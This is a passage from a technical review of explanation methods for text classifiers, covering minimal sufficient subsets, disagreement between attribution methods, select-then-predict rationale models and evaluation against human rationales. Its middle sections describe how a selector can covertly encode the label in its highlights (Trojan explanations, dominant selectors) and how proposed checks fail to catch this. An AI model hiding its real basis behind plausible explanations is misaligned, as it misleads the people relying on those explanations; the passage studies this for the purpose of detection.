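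The remaining option is to report the whole family of minimal sufficient subsets, which is unique once the model, the input, its division into parts, the masking rule and the threshold are fixed. Each subset then has a definite score, and it is sufficient if that score reaches the threshold. Comparing the sufficient subsets shows which are minimal, so the result doesn't depend on search order or tie-breaks. This holds even with random replacement values if sufficiency depends on exact probabilities, though estimates from a limited number of draws can differ.

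So an explanation method can try to recover the family of minimal sufficient subsets, and it can get that family wrong. The family still isn't a canonical explanation, because it depends on the mask and the threshold and can contain several alternative subsets.

A benchmark could accept any minimal sufficient subset, so a method that returned "Tastes" and "refreshing" would score as well as one that returned "Tastes" and "good". The benchmark wouldn't need a full list of these subsets. If adding parts never makes a sufficient subset insufficient, checking that a subset with *s* parts is sufficient and minimal takes only *s* + 1 runs of the model, one on the subset itself and one with each part removed.

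### Alternatives that masking creates

Some subsets are minimal and sufficient only because other words have been masked. Consider "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." Under Camburu and colleagues' rules, the taste score is 1, and only the first "amazing" contributes to it. (They print 0.6, but their rules and their Shapley values both give 1.) Yet "Tastes" forms a minimal sufficient subset with either "amazing". Masking "smell" removes the aspect that the second "amazing" described, so the model attaches that "amazing" to "Tastes" instead.

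"Good" and "refreshing" are real alternatives because the model links both to taste in the full review. The second "amazing" becomes evidence about taste only after masking changes what the word describes.

Putting the missing words back exposes this. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* calls a subset *super-sufficient* if it stays sufficient no matter which other parts of the input we put back. "Tastes" with the first "amazing" passes this test, but "tastes" with the second "amazing" fails once we put "smell" back, because the taste score drops to 0. Minimal deletions from the full review also expose the problem, because deleting the first "amazing" changes the score and the failing subset doesn't contain that word.

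A subset that fails this test isn't necessarily an artefact. "Amazing" and "appearance" were enough for the model that adds up the scores of different aspects, but they stop being enough when "bad" and "taste" return. The bad taste is real evidence against a high score, not a word attached to the wrong aspect, and in the full review the good smell cancels it out. Camburu and colleagues call this a genuine cancellation and suggest that users may want to see it. Researchers can tell a genuine cancellation from an artefact in a handwritten model by reading its rules, but in a neural network the test shows only that the returning words change the prediction.

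Shapley values handle the repeated word better, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second. But they also average over masked reviews, so masking can distort them. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", a model that rates only smell returns −0.3 because of "peculiar". Its Shapley values are 0.26 for "Tastes", −0.14 for "horrible" and −0.13 for "peculiar". "Tastes" gets twice the weight of "peculiar" because masking "Tastes" makes "horrible" attach to "smell". Here the minimal sufficient subset, "peculiar" with "smell", shows what the model did much more accurately.

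### Disagreement between explanation methods

Krishna and colleagues found that different methods often explain the same prediction differently, which they named the *disagreement problem*. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, they compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies a separate issue, disagreement between equally accurate models, by keeping the explanation method fixed and varying the model.

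Exact calculations can disagree even on a tiny model with a fixed mask. These are four measures of importance for the taste review:

| Measure | "Tastes" | "good" | "refreshing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when only this word disappears | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of this word alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of minimal sufficient subsets | 1 | ½ | ½ |

These results differ because the words interact and each measure treats the interaction differently, not because any of them is an error. Two methods that both divide up the whole score can disagree for the same reason. For example, the function min(a, b) returns the smaller of two numbers, so at a = 1 and b = 3 it outputs 1. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. Integrated gradients, which follows the slope along a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), assigns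 the full 1 to a, because a is the smaller number along the whole line.

Explanations can also disagree because of how researchers mask words. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that this can happen even for a feature with no interactions, if it is correlated with another feature. For example, a model might give higher scores to reviews containing "lovely" and ignore "caramel", in a collection where the two words usually appear together. If researchers replace hidden words with random ones, "caramel" gets no credit. If they fill the gaps with words that fit the rest of the review, "caramel" gets some credit, because seeing it makes "lovely" more likely to appear in the gap. *GRANITE* looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree.

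*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that asking which of two explanations is correct is "usually ill-posed", because it amounts to asking which mathematical assumptions someone prefers. It therefore recommends that researchers report those assumptions along with the explanation. That is sensible when two methods measure different things. But if two programs are meant to calculate the same Shapley values with the same mask and get different results, at least one is inaccurate. This can easily happen, because exact Shapley values take too much computation for most models and popular tools only estimate them. A low correlation between methods could reflect different questions, different masks or poor estimates, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

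Methods with different aims can select some of the same features. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For each of 100 images, they collected the pixels in the 100 smallest minimal changes they found, an average of about 60 pixels per image. They compared these with the same number of top pixels from SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The two sets shared 40% of their pixels, compared with about 8% expected for random selections of that size. Pixels that can change the prediction alone or in small groups therefore tend to get high Shapley estimates, but most of the pixels in each set were missing from the other.

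Agreement between methods does not establish that an explanation is right either. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which tests explanations of a model that detects floods in radar images, treats strong disagreement as a warning but adds that methods in close agreement can all be wrong. In the review that repeats "amazing", two exhaustive searches with the same mask would agree that "Tastes" and the second "amazing" are enough for the taste score, although that "amazing" describes the smell in the full review.

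## Models that predict only from a selected rationale

Methods that explain a finished model can disagree because nothing in the model marks one part of the input as the part it used. Lei and colleagues' design seems to supply that mark, because its predictor sees only the words that its selector chose. The argument that the selection must then be the explanation has four steps:

1. The predictor receives the selected words and nothing else.
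2. So the unselected words contributed nothing to the prediction.
3. So the prediction rests on what the selected words say.
4. So the selected words are the explanation.

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) call step 2 "certification of exclusion" and describe it as an advantage unique to this design. The design also avoids two difficulties with masking the input of a finished model. First, the predictor trains on incomplete text, so text with gaps resembles its training data. Second, it no longer matters whether other words would have been enough for the same prediction, because the model did not use them. If the argument worked, each prediction would have one explanation that was correct by design.

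### A label hidden in the number of words

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe a model that satisfies step 1 and still has a worthless explanation. Applied to beer reviews, the recipe is:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on whole reviews.
2. Build a selector that runs this classifier, then selects the first word of the review if the result is positive and the first two words if it is negative.
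3. Train a predictor to reproduce the classifier's results from the selected words.

Here is what happens to the ale review, which begins "Deep amber", and to a copy that calls the smell "foul":

| Smell in the review | Full-text classifier | Selected words | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lovely" | Good | "Deep" | One word, so good |
| "foul" | Bad | "Deep amber" | Two words, so bad |

The predictor can reproduce every one of the full-text classifier's predictions just by counting, so it can be equally accurate.

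The argument fails at step 2. Unselected words have no effect on the predictor once the selection is fixed, but they can affect the selection, because the selector reads the whole review. Replacing "lovely" with "foul" changes the selection and so reverses the prediction, although the predictor never receives either word. Step 3 also fails, because the prediction depends on the number of words the predictor receives, not on their meaning. "Deep" is still sufficient in the narrow sense that the predictor returns "good" when it receives only that word.

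Anyone who read a few of these selections would notice the trick, so Zheng and colleagues also describe a disguised version. The selector passes on the three most positive words if the classifier's result is positive and the three most negative words if it is negative. These selections would look sensible even if the classifier had based its result on "amber". Researchers could then train a single network to imitate the classifier and selector together, which would leave no separate classifier to find.

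Dai and Goebel's 2026 method trains rationale extractors using *distillation*, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The student can learn which words the teacher selects without learning why, so it could copy a hidden code along with the rationales. The method also penalises selections whose length differs from a target. This discourages a code based on length, but a selector could still signal the label through the positions of the words it selects.

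### Whether training produces such codes

Zheng and colleagues designed their selector by hand, but ordinary training also rewards selectors for encoding the label in their selection. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes the standard aim as maximising the mutual information between the selection and the label, which measures how much the selection reduces uncertainty about the label. A code for the label reduces that uncertainty just as well as real evidence does, and it usually gets a smaller length penalty because it uses fewer words.

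*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for cases where the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. If a selector and predictor train together with a penalty that grows with the number of selected features, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. For images of the ten digits, the selector can recognise the digit itself and select a different pixel position for each one, so the predictor can infer the digit from the position. L2X, an existing method, reached 96% accuracy when limited to one pixel per image.

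They also prove that joint training favours leaving out features that only determine which other features matter. In their medical example, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative about a patient's risk of death. A selector could use the troponin result to choose the relevant image and pass on only that image. The predictor could then choose which rule to apply based on which image it received. The explanation would omit troponin for every patient, even though the test result affected every prediction.

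Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give an exact definition of the problem. A selector *leaks* if the fact that it made a particular selection provides information about the label or the unselected features, beyond what the selected values provide. They illustrate it with two independent inputs, each 0 or 1, whose sum is the label:

| Inputs | What the selector shows | Label |
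|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | First input is 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | Second input is 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Second input is 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | Nothing | 0 |

If a predictor sees only that the second input is 1, the label could be 1 or 2. But a predictor that has learned how this selector chooses inputs can rule out 2, because the selector would then have shown the first input instead. It therefore gets every label right from an average of 0.75 inputs, even though predicting the label from the input values alone requires both.

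Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has no leakage exactly when

P(selection | selected values) = P(selection | all values and the label)

In other words, changing any part of the input outside the selection must never change how likely that selection is. Zheng and colleagues' selector fails this condition because it always selects "Deep" alone when the smell is "lovely" and never does when the smell is "foul".

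Oosterhuis and colleagues used this definition to test for leakage. For an artificial problem with ten yes-or-no inputs, they closely approximated the best accuracy that any leak-free selector could achieve with a given average number of selected inputs. All four existing methods they tested beat that limit, so all four leaked. One of them, TabNet, predicted perfectly from two inputs although the label depended on all ten. Because the problem was artificial and the methods trained on every possible combination of inputs, the test doesn't measure how much leakage occurs with real reviews.

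The evidence from real text is weaker. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained a separate network to predict a model's output from its mask, which gives the positions of the selected words but not the words themselves. They tested Lei and colleagues' design, a variant by Bastings and colleagues, and FRESH, a system by Jain and colleagues that trains the selector before the predictor.

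| Score from the mask alone (%) | SST-2 film reviews | AG News topics | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Lei and colleagues | 59.7 | 41.4 | 69.1 |
| Bastings and colleagues | 62.8 | 42.4 | – |
| FRESH | 52.2 | 35.4 | 54.2 |

In a second test, the network received only the length of the selected text and its counts of capital letters and various punctuation marks. For Lei and colleagues' design on IMDB, it scored 57.8%, compared with 51.2% for the same counts from the full reviews.

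Jacovi and Goldberg accept that these results don't prove that the predictors use such signals. A mask can also carry information about the label when the selector isn't using it as a code, for instance if reviewers complain at greater length than they praise. Random guessing is also easy to beat if a model predicts one label more often than the others. A perfect code would not reduce accuracy, but across 25 comparisons that Jacovi and Goldberg collected, select-then-predict models made between 0% and 199% more errors than similar models that read the full text. This is a further reason to doubt that these systems had found such a code.

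Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to keep about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy, and then trained a predictor on these fragments. This predictor classified the training reviews with about 95% accuracy. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they conclude that the fragments contained little evidence about the beer's smell. But the fragment-trained predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised the training set. The full-review predictor may also have done badly because it had never seen fragments.

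### What readers take a highlight to mean

Researchers commonly call a highlight faithful if the highlighted text was provably the predictor's only input. "Deep" meets that standard, but Jacovi and Goldberg explain that a hidden code is still objectionable because readers misunderstand what the highlight does.

Jacovi and Goldberg divide the explanation of behaviour into *causal attribution*, which identifies the chain of events that produced a decision, and *social attribution*, which is the purpose people read into that chain. People may take highlighted words as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or as evidence, chosen afterwards to support a decision based on the whole text. Select-then-predict models do not guarantee that either reading is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation *human-aligned* if the model behaves the way people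 infer from it.

They describe two ways in which a highlight can mislead readers. In a *Trojan explanation*, the highlight encodes the label in a way readers wouldn't expect, such as through its position, a count of commas, or the absence of evidence for any other class. With a *dominant selector*, the highlighted words are real evidence, but the selector has already chosen the label for other reasons. They invent a film review as an example: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and has also learned from human rationales that people don't mark such words. It chooses "negative" because of "Iran" but sends "disappointed" to the predictor, which also outputs "negative". A reader would blame the error on "disappointed", but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have made the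 prediction positive.

Their objection to the word "rationale" follows from this. It already refers to several different things in the field, and "rationalization" implies a human-like intention behind the selection that the model may not have. They prefer "highlight", though they think "rationalization" does suit the design they recommend, *predict-select-verify*:

1. The predictor classifies the full text.
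2. The selector finds a highlight.
3. The system checks that the predictor gives the same result on the highlight alone.

The highlight can't cause the prediction because it comes afterwards, and accuracy can't fall because the prediction uses the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that Trojan explanations and dominant selectors become impossible. For the film review, though, the benefit is mostly that the explanation is described more accurately. If the predictor says "negative" because of "Iran" and would also say "negative" for "disappointed" alone, "disappointed" passes the check. This shows that the word is sufficient for the prediction, but the reader still doesn't learn about "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the highlight needn't include everything the predictor considered.

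The remedy also abandons the search for a single answer, since many highlights can preserve a prediction. To choose a useful one, the method starts from a highlight that supports another label and finds the shortest addition that restores the model's original prediction. In one example, a classifier had filed a business story headlined "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit" under science and technology. Without the headline, the classifier correctly chose business. Adding back any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" restored the mistake, so even this more specific search had three equally short answers.

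Zheng and colleagues prefer to keep selecting the rationale before making the prediction, but insist that people must understand how the selector works. They tested two models on sentences from film reviews, replacing one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a word of similar meaning. Five graduate students checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 preserved the sentiment and that the original rationale was adequate for all 91 altered sentences.

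When replacing a word left the prediction unchanged, the selection still changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the less stable model, more than 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. After seeing ten examples of a model's selections, graduate students with machine learning experience tried to distinguish its real selections from mismatched ones. They got 45 of 80 right, close to chance.

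This shows that people couldn't predict the selector's behaviour, but not that the selector was passing on a hidden label. If several selections are about equally good, a small change in wording could make a selector switch between them even if it isn't passing on a label. That would still be a problem for the claim that the selection is *the* explanation.

### Attempts to close the leaks

Training the selector and predictor separately, as FRESH does, prevents them from developing a code together, because the predictor's errors never reach the selector. But the predictor can still learn any code already in the selector's choices. The code in Zheng and colleagues' recipe works perfectly even though its classifier and predictor are also trained separately.

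Jethani and colleagues go further and train the predictor on random selections that keep each feature with probability one half. During this training, the position of a selected pixel is unrelated to the digit, so a code based on position is useless. Their method, REAL-X, was still among the four that Oosterhuis and colleagues found to leak. A selector can still predict the label from the whole input and then pass on whichever real evidence supports it, as the dominant selector does with "disappointed". Training on random selections also doesn't make the selection unique, because "lovely" and "caramel" can both be real evidence for the same label.

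Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, instead check the words left behind. They add a *complement predictor*, which tries to predict the label from the unselected text, and train the selector to make it fail. The selector pays a penalty of

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

where L_p is the ordinary predictor's loss, L_c is the complement predictor's, and h is the required gap between them. Suppose h is 0.5 and a code gives the predictor a loss of 0.1. If the unselected text still describes the smell, the complement predictor might have a loss of 0.2, and the penalty is 0.4. If the selection takes in the whole description, L_c might rise to 0.69, about what a coin toss would give, and the penalty disappears.

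One example of the effect is a review that compares a beer's appearance to swamp water. A model without the complement predictor selected ". looks", "no" and "no". The full model's selection included "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

Complement control therefore stops a selector from leaving out the main evidence, but not from adding a code. Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector could pass on all the real evidence plus either the first word or the first two words as a code, and the predictor could ignore everything else. The extra words would even make the explanation look better. Complement control also doesn't always leave only one possible selection. In the earlier ale model, which needed 6 points for a good aroma score, "lovely" with "caramel" and "lovely" with "toasted" are each enough for the prediction, and the words outside either pair are not enough.

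Liu and colleagues (2025) try to remove the code by training a second selector, the attacker, to find words in each review that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. They then train the predictor to treat whatever the attacker selects as uninformative. On the beer reviews, the attacker usually fooled an ordinary predictor, but after this training it succeeded only about half the time, which is close to chance.

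Overlap with human rationales also rose in all nine beer settings. The largest gain was for appearance with about 10% of the words selected, where token F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8. Each setting used only one random seed. The attack can expose codes based on punctuation or length, but it isn't designed to catch a dominant selector, whose selected words are real evidence. It also has no rule for choosing between two equally good phrases.

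Causal approaches deal with a different problem, misleading patterns in the data. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, assume that the data come from several *environments*, such as two websites with different kinds of reviewers. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021), which applies the method to toxic language, states the requirement as

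H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z)

Here H measures the remaining uncertainty about the label Y, Z is the selection and E is the environment, meaning the website the review came from. Given the selection, the environment shouldn't improve the prediction. Training compares a predictor that receives the environment with one that doesn't, and penalises the selector if the first does better. If reviews of amber ales rate the smell highly on one website but not on the other, "amber" fails this test.

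This requirement removes "amber" as a misleading clue, but a selector can still meet it while hiding the label in the number of words it selects. If the selector is equally accurate on both websites, selecting one word for "good" and two for "bad" is equally reliable on both. The requirement also gives no basis for choosing between "lovely" and "caramel" if each predicts a good smell everywhere.

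Selecting whole sentences gives the selector fewer ways to encode a label. The ale review has 16 words and so 65,536 possible selections, but only eight if the selector must keep or drop entire sentences. The selector can no longer use punctuation or odd fragments as signals. But two selections are still enough to encode two labels. A selector could pass on the opening sentence for "good" and the closing one for "bad".

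Yu and colleagues note that beer reviews often describe each aspect in a single sentence with a clear opinion. A selector that chose sentences by topic alone would pick the one about the smell whether the smell was "lovely" or "foul", so its choice wouldn't reveal the label. Selecting a whole sentence can also remove the need to choose between alternatives such as "lovely" and "caramel", because the sentence includes both. But if a reviewer praises the smell in two separate sentences, either one would still be a sufficient selection.

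Only Oosterhuis and colleagues' method, SUWR, comes with a proof that it never leaks. It reveals features in steps, bases each choice only on the values already revealed, and never takes a feature back. On six artificial problems with separate test data, it predicted at least as well as the four leaking methods. The drawback is that it must choose its first feature without seeing any of the input. For a beer review, it would have to start by picking a position, such as the eighth word. On small pictures of clothes, it provably used only the patches it selected, but those patches don't always look like reasons. For example, it recognised a bag from three patches on the edges and an empty patch above.

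Two equally good selectors can give different explanations for the same prediction, even with no leakage. Suppose a model recommends a beer only if both the smell and the taste are good, and a particular beer fails on both. A selector that reveals the smell first can stop there, because a bad smell is enough to reject the beer. One that reveals the taste first can stop just as soon, because a bad taste is also enough. The first selector gives the smell as the explanation, and the second gives the taste.

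## What agreement between human and model rationales shows

Overlap between an extracted rationale and the words people marked doesn't show whether the model used those words. So when several extracted rationales fit the same prediction, the one most like a human rationale isn't necessarily the one to trust.

Suppose a person marks "smell is lovely" in the amber ale review. One model bases its good aroma score on "lovely" and another bases it on "amber". For either model, an extraction method could return the right words or the wrong ones:

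| Extracted rationale | Model relies on "lovely" | Model relies on "amber" |
|---|---|---|
| "smell is lovely" (high overlap) | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| "amber" (no overlap) | Unfaithful | Faithful |

Both cells in a row get the same overlap score. A method that returns "amber" may be misrepresenting a sensible model, or it may be correctly showing that the model predicts smell from colour. Researchers should replace the extraction method in the first case and the model in the second.

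Overlap between human and model rationales becomes informative once researchers know either what the model relies on or whether the extraction method is faithful. If they know that the model relies on the words people mark, low overlap counts against the extraction method. If they know that the method is faithful, low overlap shows that the model relies on something else.

High overlap is still informative without that knowledge. A method that has never seen human marks is unlikely to pick the same three words from a long review by luck. But it could pick them without relying on the model, for instance if it tends to highlight strong adjectives. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking for this by randomising the model's weights and seeing whether the explanations change. If a method still highlights "lovely" after that, its overlap with human marks isn't evidence about the model.

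### Running models on human rationales

A more direct approach is to skip the extraction method and give the model only the words that people marked. Carter and colleagues did this with the beer reviews in which annotators had marked the sentences about aroma. They took reviews whose real and predicted ratings were both high, masked everything except the marked sentences, and calculated

f(marked sentences) − f(full review)

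A result near zero means the marked sentences are enough to preserve the model's score. The results varied widely. In one review, the full text scored 0.900 and the difference was 0.003. In another, the score fell by 0.304, from 0.928 to about 0.62, which is below the 0.85 that counted as a strong positive prediction.

They then compared these differences with how closely the sufficient subsets from their search matched the marked sentences, and found a correlation of 0.491. The subsets tended to lie inside the marked sentences when those sentences preserved the score, and more often lay elsewhere when they didn't. So some of the low overlap arose because the model used text that people hadn't marked, not because the search was at fault.

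However, a correlation of 0.491 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Overlap can be low even when the marked sentences preserve the score, because another part of the review may also be enough to preserve it. Masking most of a review can also distort the model's score.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, ran a broader version of this experiment. They measured the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of human rationales on six datasets, using four kinds of model. They reversed the usual sufficiency score, so that 1 is best and 0 is worst on both measures. Four of their examples, all with the model's actual scores, show how differently a human rationale can fail:

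| Task | What people marked | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage support the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997? | Evidence that leaves out the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 |
| Is a comment with two insults a personal attack? | One of the insults | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| Does a man who "sits" on a couch contradict one "laying" on it? | "sits", "laying" | 0.002 | 0.999 |
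| Is "makes sense . have a good one" a personal attack? | Nothing | 0.971 | 0.0 |

In the first two cases, the annotators left out evidence. The researchers had asked them to mark every personal attack, so leaving out the insult went against the instructions. In the third, Carton and colleagues attribute the problem to the model, which hadn't learned that sitting rules out lying down. The fourth rationale is empty because the comment contains no attack, yet the rationale gets an excellent sufficiency score.

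On average, the human rationales didn't score especially well. Their comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa, a pretrained language model and the most accurate of the four models. On five of the six datasets, their sufficiency was lower for RoBERTa than for the much simpler logistic regression or random forest models, so the same human rationale can score worse on a more accurate model. The scores also kept fluctuating during training after RoBERTa's accuracy had settled, so a rationale can score differently on two equally accurate versions of one model.

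### Allowing for what the model predicts from nothing

The empty rationale scored 0.971 because the model predicts "no attack" for an empty text too. Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring how far the full text moves the model from its prediction on an empty text. Write p(∅) for the probability that the model gives the predicted label when it sees nothing. As long as the full text raises that probability, their corrected scores come to

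normalised sufficiency = (p(r) − p(∅)) / (p(x) − p(∅))

normalised comprehensiveness = (p(x) − p(x without r)) / (p(x) − p(∅))

with any result outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearer end. As before, x is the full text and r is the rationale. The first formula gives the share of the rise that the rationale achieves alone, and the second gives the share that disappears without it.

Suppose the model gives an empty text a 0.95 probability of "no attack" and so a 0.05 probability of "attack". Here are two comments with invented figures:

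| | Polite comment | Insulting comment |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | No attack | Attack |
| p, full text | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| p, empty text | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| p, rationale alone | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| p, rationale removed | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Sufficiency before correction | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Comprehensiveness before correction | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.33 | 0.50 |

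The rationale for the insulting comment supplies 0.75 of the 0.90 that the full text adds, while the rationale for the polite comment supplies only 0.01 of 0.03. The polite comment's rationale looks more sufficient before the correction because the model already predicts "no attack" with near certainty from empty text. For the real comment with the empty rationale, normalised sufficiency is exactly 0, because the rationale and the empty text are the same.

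On the real data, this correction sharply lowered the sufficiency of rationales for comments without an attack. It also removed a difference in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, where deleting the marked evidence had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones. Similar differences remained in the film reviews and in MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, so a default prediction can't explain those.

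The correction is less reliable when the full text barely changes the prediction. For the polite comment, a shift of 0.01 in one probability changes the normalised score by a third. If the full text doesn't raise the probability at all, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

### Accuracy and redundancy

Sufficiency measures whether the model keeps its prediction, regardless of whether that prediction is correct. When Carton and colleagues gave RoBERTa only the human rationales from MultiRC, sufficiency was 0.85, yet the model was more accurate than it was on the full text. With only the rationales, it avoided some of the mistakes it had made on the full text. Those changes lowered sufficiency even though they made the answers correct.

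They also retrained RoBERTa on the human rationales alone, so that short, broken text was no longer unfamiliar. Accuracy on rationales improved for four of the six datasets, but significantly only for E-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). This improvement may have little to do with the words, because people marked close to 40% of the text when the second sentence followed from the first but only 16% when the pair was neutral. A retrained model could therefore learn part of the label from how much people marked, just as a predictor can learn a code from a selector. Carton and colleagues think this imbalance probably contributed to the unusual result.

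Another of their experiments removes words from the human rationale at random and tracks sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Suppose people mark "lovely" and "caramel", and either word is enough for the prediction. If one is removed from the rationale, the remaining word is still enough, but so is the rest of the review, which now includes the removed word. Sufficiency therefore falls slowly while comprehensiveness falls fast. If the model needs both words together, sufficiency falls fast and comprehensiveness falls slowly.

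The human rationales for film reviews and personal attacks followed the first pattern, so they contained many interchangeable words. A method that extracts only one of these words will get a low overlap score. The rationales for MultiRC and E-SNLI mostly followed the second pattern.

### Whether sufficient rationales help in training

If a human rationale contains the evidence for a label, teaching a model to attend to it should help. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, examined whether sufficiency predicts when it will. They fine-tuned four language models of similar size, BERT, Pythia, ModernBERT and GPT-Neo, on six datasets, some of them in several versions. They used the marks in two ways:

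- In *attention regularisation*, training penalises the model if the attention weights in its last layer differ from the marked words.
- In *token classification*, a separate model learns to predict which words people marked.

For attention regularisation, they divided the model's F1 score on the original task by the score of the same model without the extra penalty. A ratio above 1 means that the human rationales helped. These are averages over three runs:

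| Task | BERT | Pythia | ModernBERT | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding arguments, familiar topics | 1.01 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Finding arguments, new topics | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Hate speech, words that anyone marked | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Hate speech, words that everyone marked | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Film reviews | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| E-SNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

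The same marks helped one model and not another. On new argument topics, they raised BERT's F1 score from 0.692 to about 0.79, close to the 0.808 it had reached on familiar topics without them, but the other three models did not improve. ModernBERT gained most on hate speech, where BERT hardly changed. On film reviews and E-SNLI, the marks made little difference to any model. With only three runs per setting, many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

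In the hate speech results, keeping every word that anyone had marked worked at least as well for all four models as keeping only the words that everyone had marked. This union was useless as a reference for the film review that 18 people annotated, but it can still be useful for training when there are fewer annotators.

Sufficiency didn't reliably predict any of this. Across datasets, BERT tended to gain more from more sufficient rationales, with a rank correlation of −0.49 (negative because a lower score means higher sufficiency). But the correlation was based on only six data points and wasn't significant, and the other models showed weak correlations or none. Sufficiency was also unrelated to how well the token classifiers did.

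Kamp and colleagues also compared individual texts, setting the 10% with the highest scores, where the unmarked words added most to the probability of the correct label, against the 10% with the lowest. Contrary to expectations, BERT with attention regularisation was right 62 percentage points more often on the high-scoring texts when tested on new argument topics. For ModernBERT on its best task, the gap was one point. They conclude that the score measures how marked and unmarked words interact, and propose calling it *contextual impact*.

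Part of that pattern follows from how the score is calculated, at least for the models without regularisation. The score is the probability of the correct label on the full text minus that label's probability on the rationale. It can exceed 0.5 only if the full-text probability exceeds 0.5, which makes the prediction correct. It can fall below −0.5 only if the full-text probability is below 0.5, which makes the prediction wrong in a task with two labels. Extreme scores are therefore weak evidence of the quality of the human rationales.

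### Short rationales and human readers

A rationale can also contain enough for a model to make a prediction but not enough for a person to do so. Researchers often prefer the shortest sufficient rationale because they assume it is the easiest to understand. Shen, Wu and colleagues tested that assumption in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022), using LimitedInk, a select-then-predict system that extracts a rationale of any chosen length.

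They took 100 film reviews that the system had classified correctly and extracted between 10% and 50% of each one. As a control, they chose random stretches of the same total length, in about as many pieces. Online workers then guessed whether the full review was positive or negative. No worker saw the same review twice, because they could then have pieced the text together.

When workers saw 10% of the text, they guessed the model's label correctly 61% of the time from the rationales and 63% of the time from random text. From 20% upwards, the rationales helped more than random text, and accuracy began to level off when workers saw around 40% of the text. In one of the researchers' examples, a very short rationale includes "life-affirming" but omits the "not" before it, so the reader misunderstands the review even though the model's label is right.

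The study suggests that the shortest rationales were no more helpful than random text, but the two-point difference is not good evidence that they were worse. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference between the two groups, but their test compares how often people answered "positive" or "negative", not how often they were right. Because the system had classified every review correctly, the study also can't show whether rationales help people predict the system's mistakes. It doesn't cover other extraction methods or kinds of text.

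LimitedInk's agreement with human marks did not reveal this problem. Shen and colleagues compared LimitedInk with earlier systems on the same film review dataset, and it had the highest token F1, 0.34. But it selected half of each review and recovered half of the marked words. A random half of the words would also include half of them on average.

### The dispute over plausibility

Overlap with human marks is one way of measuring plausibility, and researchers rely on plausibility heavily. Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, cite a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.)

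Jin and colleagues recommend against using agreement with human rationales to evaluate or improve explanation methods. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they hold that human annotations can't show how a model decided. They think researchers overlook this because human annotations are a reasonable standard for judging predictions, where the model's job is to reproduce human labels. For a given explanation, how convincing people find it depends on the people and provides no further information about the model.

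Their main worry is *misleading explanations*, their term for plausible explanations of wrong predictions. Suppose a model classifies 100 reviews and gets 80 right. Method A gives convincing explanations for all 100 predictions, while Method B gives them for 75 of the correct predictions and 5 of the wrong ones.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing explanations | 100 | 80 |
| Correct predictions among them | 80 | 75 |
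| Accuracy if users accept only convincing ones | 80% | 94% |

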